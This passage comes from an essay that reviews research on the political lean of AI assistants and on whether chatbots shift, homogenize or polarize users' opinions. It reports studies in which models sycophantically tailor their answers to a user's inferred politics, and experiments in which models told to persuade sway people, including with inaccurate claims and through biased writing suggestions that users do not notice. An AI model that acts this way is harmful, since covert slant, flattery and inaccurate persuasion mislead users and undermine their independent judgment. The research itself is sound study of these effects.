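These faults don't explain away the lean. When Debevc and colleagues averaged over 300 combinations of language, wording and option order, the larger models still scored as left-libertarian. Barmettler cites a finding that the choice of model accounts for over 90% of the variation in scores and the phrasing for under 2%, which suggests that comparisons between models are sounder than any single score. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) concedes that many of the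 studies have poor methods but treats their number as convincing. That argument is weak, because studies that share a fault can all be wrong in the same way. It is more persuasive that survey comparisons and ordinary users point the same way.

Barmettler's second experiment is harder to reconcile with a fixed left-wing position. Eight leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums after reading a summary from the official booklet. This time they agreed most with the parties of the centre and centre-right, and a model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict its votes. Grok voted no 45 times and Mistral 40 times, on progressive and conservative proposals alike, so their main preference was apparently the status quo. Barmettler concludes that models behave like cautious civil servants when facing a concrete decision.

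Another possible explanation, at least for some of the models, is that they are reproducing referendum results from their training text. GPT-5.4's answers matched the Swiss majority in 47 of the 48 referendums, including 12 of the 13 closest, and no political outlook predicts such close votes that well. The referendums took place between 2021 and 2026, so many of the results were probably in the model's training text. A model that reproduces results will look centrist in Switzerland because the centre parties are usually on the winning side. Ruling out this explanation would require repeating the experiment before a vote takes place.

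Törnberg and Schimmel raise a different doubt, about sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to fit its answer to what it infers the user believes. When they began each of 500 partisan questions with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share of answers closer to Democrats than to Republicans fell from 70–77% to 14–43%, depending on the model. Introducing the asker as a progressive Democrat instead raised the share only to 85–93%. When the researchers left out the introduction and asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. In 75% of cases, the models also identified the Democrats' preferred answer as the one this person wanted to hear. Audits may therefore partly reflect how models answer people they take to be researchers.

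The experiment shows convincingly that no single number describes a model's politics, but it is less convincing about the professor. A model's report of what the asker wants may follow from the answer it was about to give. Models that started further left also moved further right, which Törnberg and Schimmel take as a sign of accommodation. But the experiment covered only six models, and the shift is measured from the starting point, so the two quantities are not independent.

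Their own check with other askers suggests otherwise. An "ordinary American" and a retiree got answers slightly to the right of the default, and a student doing homework got practically the default answers. On the same questions, answers to the conservative Republican shifted more than ten times as far as any of these. Someone who reveals nothing about their politics would therefore probably get the left-leaning answers too, which is the situation the critics' second claim describes.

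### Models that play a centrist

In a study reported in September 2026, Debevc and colleagues told eight models to answer the Political Compass as a centrist. The models were four sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, which anyone can download. These models are weaker than the leading assistants, so the result may not carry over to ChatGPT or Claude.

By default, the largest Gemma model chose one of the two "strongly" options about 60% of the time. When told to answer as a centrist, it chose them about a quarter of the time, but the direction of its answers hardly changed. The share of economic answers that pointed left fell from 71% to 64%, and the share of social answers that pointed in the libertarian direction went from 70% to 71%. Random answers would give 50%. The largest Qwen model behaved similarly.

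The models could shift their answers when given a role. The second-largest Gemma model, for example, had an economic score of −2.7 by default, +6.9 as a free-market enthusiast and −7.4 as a Marxist. Debevc and colleagues suggest that the models in effect "perceive" their default stance as centrist, although the same answers score as left-libertarian. If so, a user who asks for a moderate view will get the usual view in milder words. This is close to what Gramsci meant by common sense, because people who consider a view moderate have little reason to examine it.

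The test may account for some of this. Its propositions include claims that some races are superior and that a one-party state has advantages. Most moderate people would reject both, and the test counts rejecting them as libertarian. It has no neutral option, so a centrist has to pick a side on every proposition. Törnberg and Schimmel count 36 propositions worded towards the right and 20 worded towards the left. Human centrists might well score as left-libertarian too. Until someone gives them the same test, the finding shows only that the models' centrist and default answers lean the same way, not that either is far from the real centre.

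Other evidence about where models place the middle is mixed. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) had models predict how Americans would rate the candidates in 2024. Many put Kamala Harris's favourable ratings at 60–80% or more when polls were split almost evenly, while their errors about Trump were smaller and went in both directions. This is consistent with models placing the middle too far left. But *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning, whereas a model that placed the middle too far left should label them as right-leaning.

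Softer answers may still be useful. In the Westwood study, telling the models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted, particularly to Republicans. If that instruction worked as the centrist one did, users were responding to a change in tone, and the answers may have leaned the same way as before.

### Whose common sense it is

A critic who uses Gramsci's theory also has to say whose worldview the answers reflect. The sources suggest three candidates: the owners of the AI companies, the educated Westerners who wrote most of the web, and a progressive professional class that includes the companies' staff.

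If the answers reflect the owners' common sense, they should protect the owners' interests whatever position they take on culture. Answers on corporate tax, unions and AI regulation should be friendlier to business than the training text would suggest, and they should change when the owners' interests do. Andrew Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that, without better tools for measuring bias, technology executives are left to decide the ideological direction of the models. Grok shows that an owner can use this power, but owners may not use it to defend their class. The largest Gemma model gave left-leaning answers to 71% of the economic propositions, which is probably not what Google's shareholders wanted.

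The Swiss referendums support the owners' reading a little more. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 37 percentage points less on the referendums than on the questionnaire, but with the pro-business FDP only 6 points less. Part of the difference arises because the questionnaire allowed four answers and the referendums only two. Still, a model that is progressive about principles and cautious about actual laws would suit most owners quite well.

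Zuckerman attributes the lean to the people who wrote the web text used to train the models. If that is right, the lean should already be there after pretraining, companies that use the same web text should end up with similar models, and the answers should change with the language of the text. Barmettler found that leading models from different families agreed with one another more (92.3%) than Swiss politicians of the same party did (88.6%). But Barmettler also cites evidence against Zuckerman's explanation, from work in which models started near the centre after pretraining and moved left when developers trained them to follow instructions. That evidence is ambiguous because a score near the centre can come from answers with no direction at all, as Debevc and colleagues' smallest model shows.

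If the lean comes from a professional class, it should appear during preference training and be stronger on cultural questions than on economic ones. Santurkar's early results fit this theory, as does Sakhawat and colleagues' finding that closed models are markedly more progressive on culture than models anyone can download. Barmettler, though, found no such difference on the Swiss questionnaire. The raters also don't fit the theory well. When OpenAI surveyed some of the contractors who had rated answers for a 2022 model, Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans. If a professional class is responsible, it is more likely to be the staff who write the raters' instructions.

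*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* argues that aligning a model with human values will always push it to the left, an explanation that doesn't depend on class. Grok is evidence against the claim that this always happens.

The lean may come from both the web writers and the professional staff. The web text would supply the range of views that educated people express, and later training would favour one part of that range. Researchers could test this by training copies of one pretrained model, changing only the raters for some copies and only the written rules for others. If all the copies leaned the same way, the text would be the likely source. If they diverged, the difference would show whether the raters or the rules mattered more.

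That experiment wouldn't settle the case against the owners, because general questionnaires contain few questions about issues that affect an AI company's profits. A better test would be to ask assistants from several companies whether AI firms should pay for the writing they train on, or whether data centres should pay more for electricity, and compare their answers with a survey of the public.

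## Whether users come to hold the assistant's view

An answer that favours one side affects public opinion only if people take up its view. Suppose Denise reads in such an answer that sick pay has to support the genuinely ill without discouraging anyone from going back to work. If a pollster rings an hour later, she may say that sick pay is high enough, and she may use the phrase she read in a message to her shop steward that evening. A month later she may still think sick pay is high enough, or she may have forgotten the exchange. She may also sign the union's petition anyway when it comes round again.

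An assistant can lead someone to repeat a view, agree with it in a survey, still hold it weeks later, or act on it, and it can produce any one of these effects without the others. Experiments mostly measure the first two, because researchers can do that within half an hour. Gramsci's claim depends on the last two. A belief that Denise has lost by next month isn't part of what she takes for granted, and one that never affects what she does or doesn't do can't support anybody's leadership. But the effect of a single conversation could fade within a month and still be enough if Denise gets the same sort of answer every week.

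### Writing with a biased assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others got suggestions for their next sentences from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. People whose assistant praised social media were twice as likely to argue that it is good as those who wrote alone, and a critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the approving assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

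The assistants changed what people wrote much more than what they said they believed. The effect was about 0.5 standard deviations on the posts and about 0.2 on the survey answers. Some writers were in a hurry, and those who finished in under 160 seconds followed the assistant most closely, but people who took four to six minutes were affected too.

Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell, published a larger test, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, in *Science Advances* in March 2026. It included two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some got suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, each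 about 24 words long, and could accept them with the tab key. Others read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing without help, and a control group got neither.

The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered four issues: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the issue. The researchers had asked these participants for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's views changed.

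People who wrote with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a 1-to-5 scale running from a firm no to a firm yes. In the second experiment, the control group didn't move. The suggestions also had more effect than the list of arguments, so the arguments alone can't explain the shift. Even the roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment who accepted no suggestions moved towards the assistant's side. Jakesch and colleagues had found that people accept fewer suggestions from an assistant they disagree with, so this group probably started further from its position, which makes their shift more striking.

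Williams-Ceci offers three possible mechanisms. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or find that the assistant's arguments come to mind more easily. The experiments can't distinguish between these mechanisms, and they measured opinions only shortly after the task.

About three-quarters of participants called the assistant's suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the 2023 experiment, 30% of people who disagreed with the assistant noticed that it was unbalanced, but only 10% of those who agreed with it did. This is a problem for anyone who relies on users to report bias, because users who share the assistant's assumptions are the least likely to notice it.

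### When a warning helps

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci's team warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it right afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift, as her co-author Mor Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Other warnings have worked. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a model argued against people's misconceptions in conversation. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who had first read that the model was biased against their own party, it fell by 0.86 points after a strong version of the message (28% less) and 0.93 after a mild one (23% less). In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, participants judged whether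 tissue samples showed a disease, first with an AI's recommendations and then alone. A warning about errors made them less likely to pick up the AI's bias.

The most likely explanation is that a warning helps when people can act on it. Someone classifying tissue can look at the sample again, and a Republican who hears that a model is biased against Republicans knows which way to correct for it. But a writer who has just put an argument against the death penalty into her own words has nothing to check it against. The studies also differ in other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test.

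Warnings that make an assistant less persuasive can also keep it from correcting false beliefs, as happened in the study of misconceptions. The study's published version, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, reports that the strong warning made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. Even the strong warning reduced the persuasive effect by only about a quarter.

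### Models told to persuade

In 2025 Jillian Fisher and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk with a model that had a liberal slant, a conservative slant or neither. The participants gave their opinions on little-known policies and divided a city's budget as if they were its mayor. They tended to move towards their model's slant, even when it went against their own party. People who knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

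Two much larger studies appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025. In the *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 issues. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. Conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

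The *Nature* study, led by Hause Lin, covered real elections. In the United States in 2024, a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the following year, the effects on opposing voters were about 10 points.

These results are a poor guide to how an answer about sick pay would affect Denise, mainly because the models were told to argue one side and win. In the *Science* study, GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to persuade with information, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But a default answer includes claims on both sides. If a reply had ten claims for higher sick pay and seven against, and opposing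 claims cancelled out, it would move opinion about one point toward higher sick pay. This is a rough guess, since the 0.3 figure comes from a correlation.

The participants were also paid volunteers who stayed for nine minutes on average, whereas Denise may read three paragraphs and go back to work. Another difference could make the effect on her stronger, since a reply that looks balanced gives her less reason to resist.

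A later experiment confirms how much the volume of claims matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models were 4.6 points more persuasive than elite competitive debaters. In a follow-up, a model that had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters was no more persuasive than the debaters were after coaching. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

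### Assistants with no side to argue

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary use. Its 616 British participants rated feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group only recorded a short statement of their views. With no assigned position, the model moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". When the researchers told it to maintain that position, though not to persuade anyone, it moved them 0.96 points. When they told it to maintain the opposite position, it moved them 0.38 points the other way. The model's default effect was therefore nearly two-fifths of its effect when told to maintain the same view.

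The default moved people more if they had started out disagreeing with it, so it wasn't just confirming what they already thought. Sycophancy, here meaning flattery and a reluctance to challenge the user, appeared in 98% of the default conversations. It made the model seem more persuasive but had no measurable connection with how far opinions moved, so people's sense of being persuaded is a bad measure of how much they adopt the assistant's view.

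The experiment tested one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. Its control group had no conversation, so ten minutes of talking with a neutral person might have moved people the same way. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), an earlier study of American politics, Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered voters discuss the presidential candidates with three models that hadn't been told to persuade them. Biden's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points. By contrast, Frantzi and colleagues cite work in which talking to neutral models raised people's trust but didn't change their attitudes.

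*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) is the broadest test. It recruited 4,088 Americans, most of whom discussed policy proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The rest talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On American political questions, answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.37 for feminism, because it counts movement in either direction, including by people who would have answered differently the second time anyway.

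Hewitt and colleagues compared the changes with those in deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced briefings, question experts and discuss the issues in small groups. Across the 65 proposals, opinions tended to move in the same direction after people talked to a model as they had in the polls. Some of the changes may therefore come from learning more about the subject, and critics who treat every change of mind as manipulation have to explain this result. However, it doesn't show that the models changed minds in the same way as the polls. Deliberative polls also involve assumptions, since somebody has to choose what goes into the briefings.

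There is also direct evidence of learning. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute found that talking to an AI increased political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. Users of a chatbot built for voters, described in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), generally agreed that they understood the political landscape better, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. Such self-reports deserve some caution because, in the experiment with the debaters, people who heard inaccurate claims felt they had learned a lot just as often as people who heard accurate ones.

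### How much is left months later

In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Few experiments have followed participants for longer, but the team that tested the debaters contacted its participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 responded. The models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

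If the effect of a default answer fades at the same rate, the shift of 3.7 points on a 100-point scale for feminism would shrink to about half a point by then. The follow-up survey had a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points, so it would have needed more than eight times as many people to detect an effect that small. Researchers will therefore probably fail to detect a lasting effect of one ordinary conversation, even if there is one.

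Repetition could make up for some of the fading. Suppose every conversation moves Denise by *s* points and a fraction *r* of her accumulated movement survives until the next one. After many conversations, the total approaches

*s* / (1 − *r*)

If she asks once a month, moves 2 points each time and keeps 40% of the change from one month to the next, the total approaches 3.3 points. If she asks once a week and forgets at the same monthly rate, she keeps about 80% from one conversation to the next, and the total approaches 10 points. The weekly figure is a high estimate, because an argument probably has less effect the fifth time and few people ask about sick pay every week. The formula fits better if questions about benefits, pensions or a relative who seems lazy all shift the same belief. It is not yet known whether repeated conversations add up in this way.

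### From opinion to action

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested a situation close to Denise's petition. Their 14,779 British participants talked with a model for about seven minutes and could then sign a real petition on a subject such as child poverty or nuclear disarmament by giving their name and email address. In the treatment groups, the model tried to persuade them to sign, which raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

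The versions of the model that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Fifteen conditions are too few to rule out a connection, since the result is compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.5. But other findings in the study also suggest the two effects work differently. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions and the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

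Assistants usually explain things and don't ask anyone to sign a petition, so their default answers are more likely to change what Denise thinks about sick pay than to make her act on it. Gramsci, though, thought the important effect was passivity, which these experiments didn't test for. Researchers could test for it by giving people a default answer on sick pay, offering them the petition without any encouragement, and checking whether fewer sign than in a group that talked about travel. Effects on behaviour also seem to fade. In a separate experiment with donations to Save the Children, a model raised far more money than professional fundraisers, but four and a half months later its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable.

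### Whether small effects add up

Sceptics about mass persuasion have good evidence. Alexander Coppock and colleagues found in 59 experiments that political advertisements have small effects, whatever the message and whoever sees it. People have existing opinions and limited attention, and they also hear from shop stewards, family and television. Political questions make up a small share of what people ask assistants, and even these are mostly practical, such as a request for help with a benefits form rather than for an opinion about the welfare state. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seeking information, writing and working with documents account for 89.5% of users' turns in political conversations.

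That last point is weaker than it looks, because Williams-Ceci found people changing their minds without noticing when they had help with writing. The other sources are also at a disadvantage if Denise asks the assistant whether to believe them. But the critics' main reply is that small effects matter when they all push opinion in the same direction. Advertisements for two parties largely cancel each other out, whereas most leading assistants lean the same way on many American issues. Hewitt and colleagues also found no significant overall difference between six of them in how they moved opinions.

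Naaman told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". About seven million people voted there in 2024. If a quarter of them discussed the election with an assistant, it would have to change the votes of slightly more than 1% of that group, all in the same direction. That seems possible in a close race, particularly because the effect of a conversation in the final week has little time to fade. But a good television debate or a rainy polling day could also swing a close race, so being able to do so does not make assistants hegemonic.

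A lasting change in common sense is harder to establish. Most of these experiments asked people where they stood on a proposal, such as a ban on fracking, and not what they took for granted when they answered. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) comes closer to measuring the latter. It used one model with a deontological outlook, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, and another with a utilitarian outlook, which judges acts by their consequences. The utilitarian model made people's moral leanings more utilitarian, but this shift didn't carry over into their views on any of the policies tested. The shift after talking to the deontological model did carry over, and went with lower support for ten policies, including legal euthanasia. So an assistant can sometimes change people's principles and, through them, their opinions on particular laws,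 but the first change doesn't always lead to the second.

An experiment on common sense would have to ask an open-ended question. Some weeks after the conversation, a researcher could ask Denise what the sick pay argument is about and note whether she mentions the weekly rate, people who cheat, or the boxes that hurt Tom's back.

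## Whether opinions converge, split or mirror each user

If everyone who asks an assistant about sick pay moves a little towards the same answer, a country's opinions on sick pay will grow more alike. That won't happen if conservatives and progressives use different assistants with different politics, or if one assistant tells each of them roughly what they already think.

| Outcome | The assistants' answers | The public's opinions |
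|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Much the same from every assistant to every user | The range of views narrows |
| Splitting | Different between assistants, but the same for all users of one | Users of one assistant grow more alike, and users of rival assistants grow apart |
| Mirroring | Different for each user, depending on what the assistant knows about them | People stay where they were, perhaps with more confidence |

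These outcomes can mix, and some simple arithmetic shows how they compete. On a scale from 0 (cut sick pay) to 10 (raise it a lot), suppose Denise is at 4, Tom is at 8 and the assistant's default answer is at 7. If each of them moves a tenth of the way towards the answer, Denise ends up at 4.3 and Tom at 7.9, and the gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 3.6. Now suppose the assistant first shifts its answer a fraction *m* of the way from its default *d* to the user's own view *u*. If the user covers a fraction *k* of the distance that remains, the user's opinion changes by

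*k*(1 − *m*)(*d* − *u*)

With *k* still at a tenth, the gap shrinks only to 3.8 when *m* is 0.5 and doesn't shrink at all when *m* is 1. If instead Denise's assistant has a default of 2, Tom's has a default of 9, and neither mirrors its user, the gap widens to 4.3.

### Wording, ideas and opinions

The shop steward and the warehouse's owner could both ask an assistant to polish a letter to their member of parliament. The letters might have the same opening and tone, although one asks for higher sick pay and the other for lower. Denise and the owner both oppose a rise in sick pay, but she is thinking of self-reliance and he of his costs. People can therefore write alike and disagree, or agree for different reasons. Little evidence exists about people's opinions, and critics often cite the plentiful evidence about wording as if it showed what people think.

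*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews the research on homogenization, a fall in the variety of views or expression across a group of people. It treats language, perspective and reasoning separately. Its evidence is strongest on language, where it cites findings that writing style is becoming less varied on Reddit and in scientific articles.

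Most of the evidence on perspective that Sourati and colleagues cite describes the models. For example, a model asked to speak for a social group tends to give the group's average opinion and leave out the disagreement within it. Their claim that users' own perspectives narrow as a result rests mainly on a plausible argument, not on measurements of users' opinions. They point out that the ideas that come to mind depend on cues from a person's surroundings, and that an assistant gives millions of people the same cues.

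### How alike the answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of how similar models' answers are. The researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. A program turned every answer into a list of numbers, and the researchers compared these lists in pairs. Identical texts score 1 on this measure, and unrelated texts score close to 0.

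In 79% of cases, a model's different answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models produced an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, sorted the original models' answers by idea and compared only those that answered the same request with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, because they shared a topic, a language and a chatty style. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with about 61% of all pairs in the original study, even under a setting meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but much of the similarity comes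 from answering the same question.

A high score may also be normal for people. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and nobody knows how often a random group of people would make it today. The researchers tried to find out by paying people to answer three of the requests, but gave up because they suspected language models had written most of the answers.

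They also found that users can get more variety by asking for it. Prompts that asked for something startling, or for something other models wouldn't choose, reduced the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. Someone who simply asks what to think about sick pay won't get this extra variety.

The measure is also weak for contested questions because an essay for a wealth tax and an essay against it would probably score as very similar if both used the same five-paragraph style. Most requests in the wider collection were for creative writing, such as slogans and stories. The study is therefore weak evidence that the models agree about politics, though it is good evidence that their phrasing and ideas overlap.

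Miyazaki and Hall's study of voting advice in Japan provides more direct evidence of agreement. Five models from three companies all tended to recommend the Communist Party to left-leaning voters, although other left-leaning parties were available. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the party's unusually open website, in a country where the big news outlets block AI companies from reading their pages. The models adapted to the voter's general outlook but agreed on a party, so the same answer showed both mirroring and convergence.

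### What happens to people's own writing

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half wrote alone, and the others got suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The model often first suggested pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

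The average similarity between an Indian and an American text was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Texts also became more alike within each country, but by less. Indian writers had to correct suggestions more often than American writers did, and they gained less speed from each one they accepted.

Some of this effect is mechanical, because suggestions supplied about 53% of the text in the Indians' essays and 42% in the Americans', and texts that share an author will resemble each other. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test whether an Indian who accepted the suggestion of pizza later preferred it to biryani. But their experiment does show that a reader of these essays would get a more American picture of India than the writers would have given unaided. That could affect common sense even if no writer changed her mind, because people partly learn what is normal from what others write.

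Writing can also become more uniform in form while its content stays varied. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 1,375 student essays, some about car-free cities and others about whether America's Electoral College works, in three ways each. Variation in how the essays held together fell by 70–78%, while variation in their scores for plurality of perspectives rose. More specific instructions also increased the variation in depth of argument. No student took part in the rewriting, and another model did the scoring, so the study doesn't show what students would think after such help. But its results are a reason not to assume that essays with similar structure have lost perspectives.

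### Discussions that became more varied

The best evidence against convergence comes from a discussion about Thanksgiving. In November 2026, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee had 221 students at an American university share holiday memories in nine online threads (*AI-human hybrid conversations*, 2026). Three threads had only human members, three included ordinary AI agents, and three included agents with personas based on real Reddit users.

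The average similarity of the students' own posts was 0.40 without AI, 0.30 with the ordinary agents and 0.31 with the personas. These scores aren't comparable with the ones above because the studies used different programs to compare texts. Students without AI wrote mostly about common themes such as football and Thanksgiving with friends. Students with AI in the thread wrote more often about games, films, other holidays and personal stories.

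The agents probably helped by asking questions; 68% of the ordinary agents' posts included one. When a student wrote that the family dog had eaten the holiday meal, an agent asked whether enough was left to save dinner, and the student replied with more of the story. The agents weren't more imaginative than the students. When Chakraborty and colleagues had ordinary agents continue Reddit threads by themselves, the agents' comments had an average similarity of 0.541, compared with 0.225 for the human originals.

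With only three threads per condition, one unusual thread could account for much of the difference. The topic is a more basic limit, because nobody needs to agree or disagree about a Thanksgiving memory. When asked about sick pay, an assistant may also end its reply with a question, but by then it has already supplied the considerations for the user to weigh. Still, the result refutes the assumption that contact with uniform text always makes people more uniform.

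How the help is arranged seems to matter too. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, had people write essays on questions such as what students should learn at school. People who worked with two assistants in different roles kept more variety in their ideas than people who worked with one. In ordinary use, though, Denise would have to make the effort to open a second app.

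### Rival assistants for rival publics

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes how assistants could come to resemble partisan newspapers without any owner planning it. People choose an assistant that suits their politics, the company trains it on its users' feedback, and the assistant moves towards those users' views. As assistants grow further apart, each attracts a more partisan audience.

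There is good evidence for the first step. In an experiment by several of the same researchers, 1,884 Americans saw answers from four AI systems and then chose one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers. In 71% of cases, people returned to a model they had preferred before. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), participants chose between a left-wing and a right-wing fact-checking bot. The left-wing bot attracted 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates, and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-wing one. If moderates choose the same way outside the laboratory, most of them will use the same assistants as liberals.

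Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback. One copy learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse. The researchers then asked both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. The two copies chose different answers on 12% of the questions for Mistral's model, 21% for OpenAI's open model and 41% for a small Qwen model. In every run, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave more Democratic answers on average. For the Qwen model, much of the difference remained on subjects left out of the training, such as foreign policy.

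The researchers chose such lopsided audiences to make the mechanism visible, not to estimate how strong it is now. In their choice experiment, the partisan gap was about 10 percentage points at first and 20 points in a later task. With two assistants and equally large parties, a 20-point gap would give each assistant an audience split roughly 60% to 40% between the parties. That 20-point lead would be a quarter of the 80-point lead in the training experiment. The simulated users were also more partisan than real ones, since each simulated Democrat always preferred the available answer most popular among Democrats. With gentler training, the copies differed on less than 4% of the questions.

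In a smaller test, the researchers gradually replaced each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole population, and the split almost disappeared.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions on which the copies differed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Each condition ran only once, on a single very small model, so the exact percentages mean little. In the last row, both copies had the same kind of audience, so the remaining 3.8% is probably chance variation in training. The main experiment had no such comparison, and some of its divergence must be chance too.

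To see what happens when choice and training repeat, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four assistants. Each assistant has a political position *z* between −1 and +1, and after every round it becomes

*z* + *η*(*f* − *z*) − *λz*

where *f* is the average feedback from its users, *η* is how strongly it responds to them, and *λ* is how strongly the company pulls it back to the centre. If the audience stays the same, the position settles at *ηf*/(*η* + *λ*). A 90–10 audience in this simulation has an average of 0.32. With *η* at 0.05 and *λ* at 0.01, its assistant ends up at about 0.27. If the company pulls five times as hard, it ends up at 0.16. In the full simulation audiences also move, and small initial differences can grow. Whether they do depends on how strongly users notice political differences between assistants, and the experimental evidence is compatible with either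 result.

Nobody has yet shown the whole cycle in real products. The gap between Grok and GPT in the midterm test doesn't prove it. Grok's search results and its owner's instructions could also explain the gap, and an owner can divide the market faster than feedback can.

Andrew Hall told Stanford GSB that separate models for different political views would lower the stakes, because no company would seem to dictate values to everyone. He also wondered whether it is good for people to use an AI that tells them only what they already believe. Pooled feedback avoids that problem, but somebody must decide whose preferences count and how much weight a minority gets.

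### A different answer for each user

A single assistant can also suit users in every political camp by adjusting its answers to whoever is asking. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 adjusted most to conservative Republicans. On average, the six models shifted about eight times as far for conservative Republicans as for progressive Democrats, whose preferred answers were already close to the models' defaults.

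Users rarely state their party, but chat assistants may be able to infer it. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) had two models infer a person's party from ordinary online texts. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, which let the assistant carry information about a user from one conversation to the next. The researchers entered typical Democratic or Republican opinions, then asked eight questions on other subjects, and ChatGPT adjusted its answers to the politics it had inferred. With no information about the user, its answers most resembled those it gave to left-leaning users. OpenAI's current rules forbid this kind of inference.

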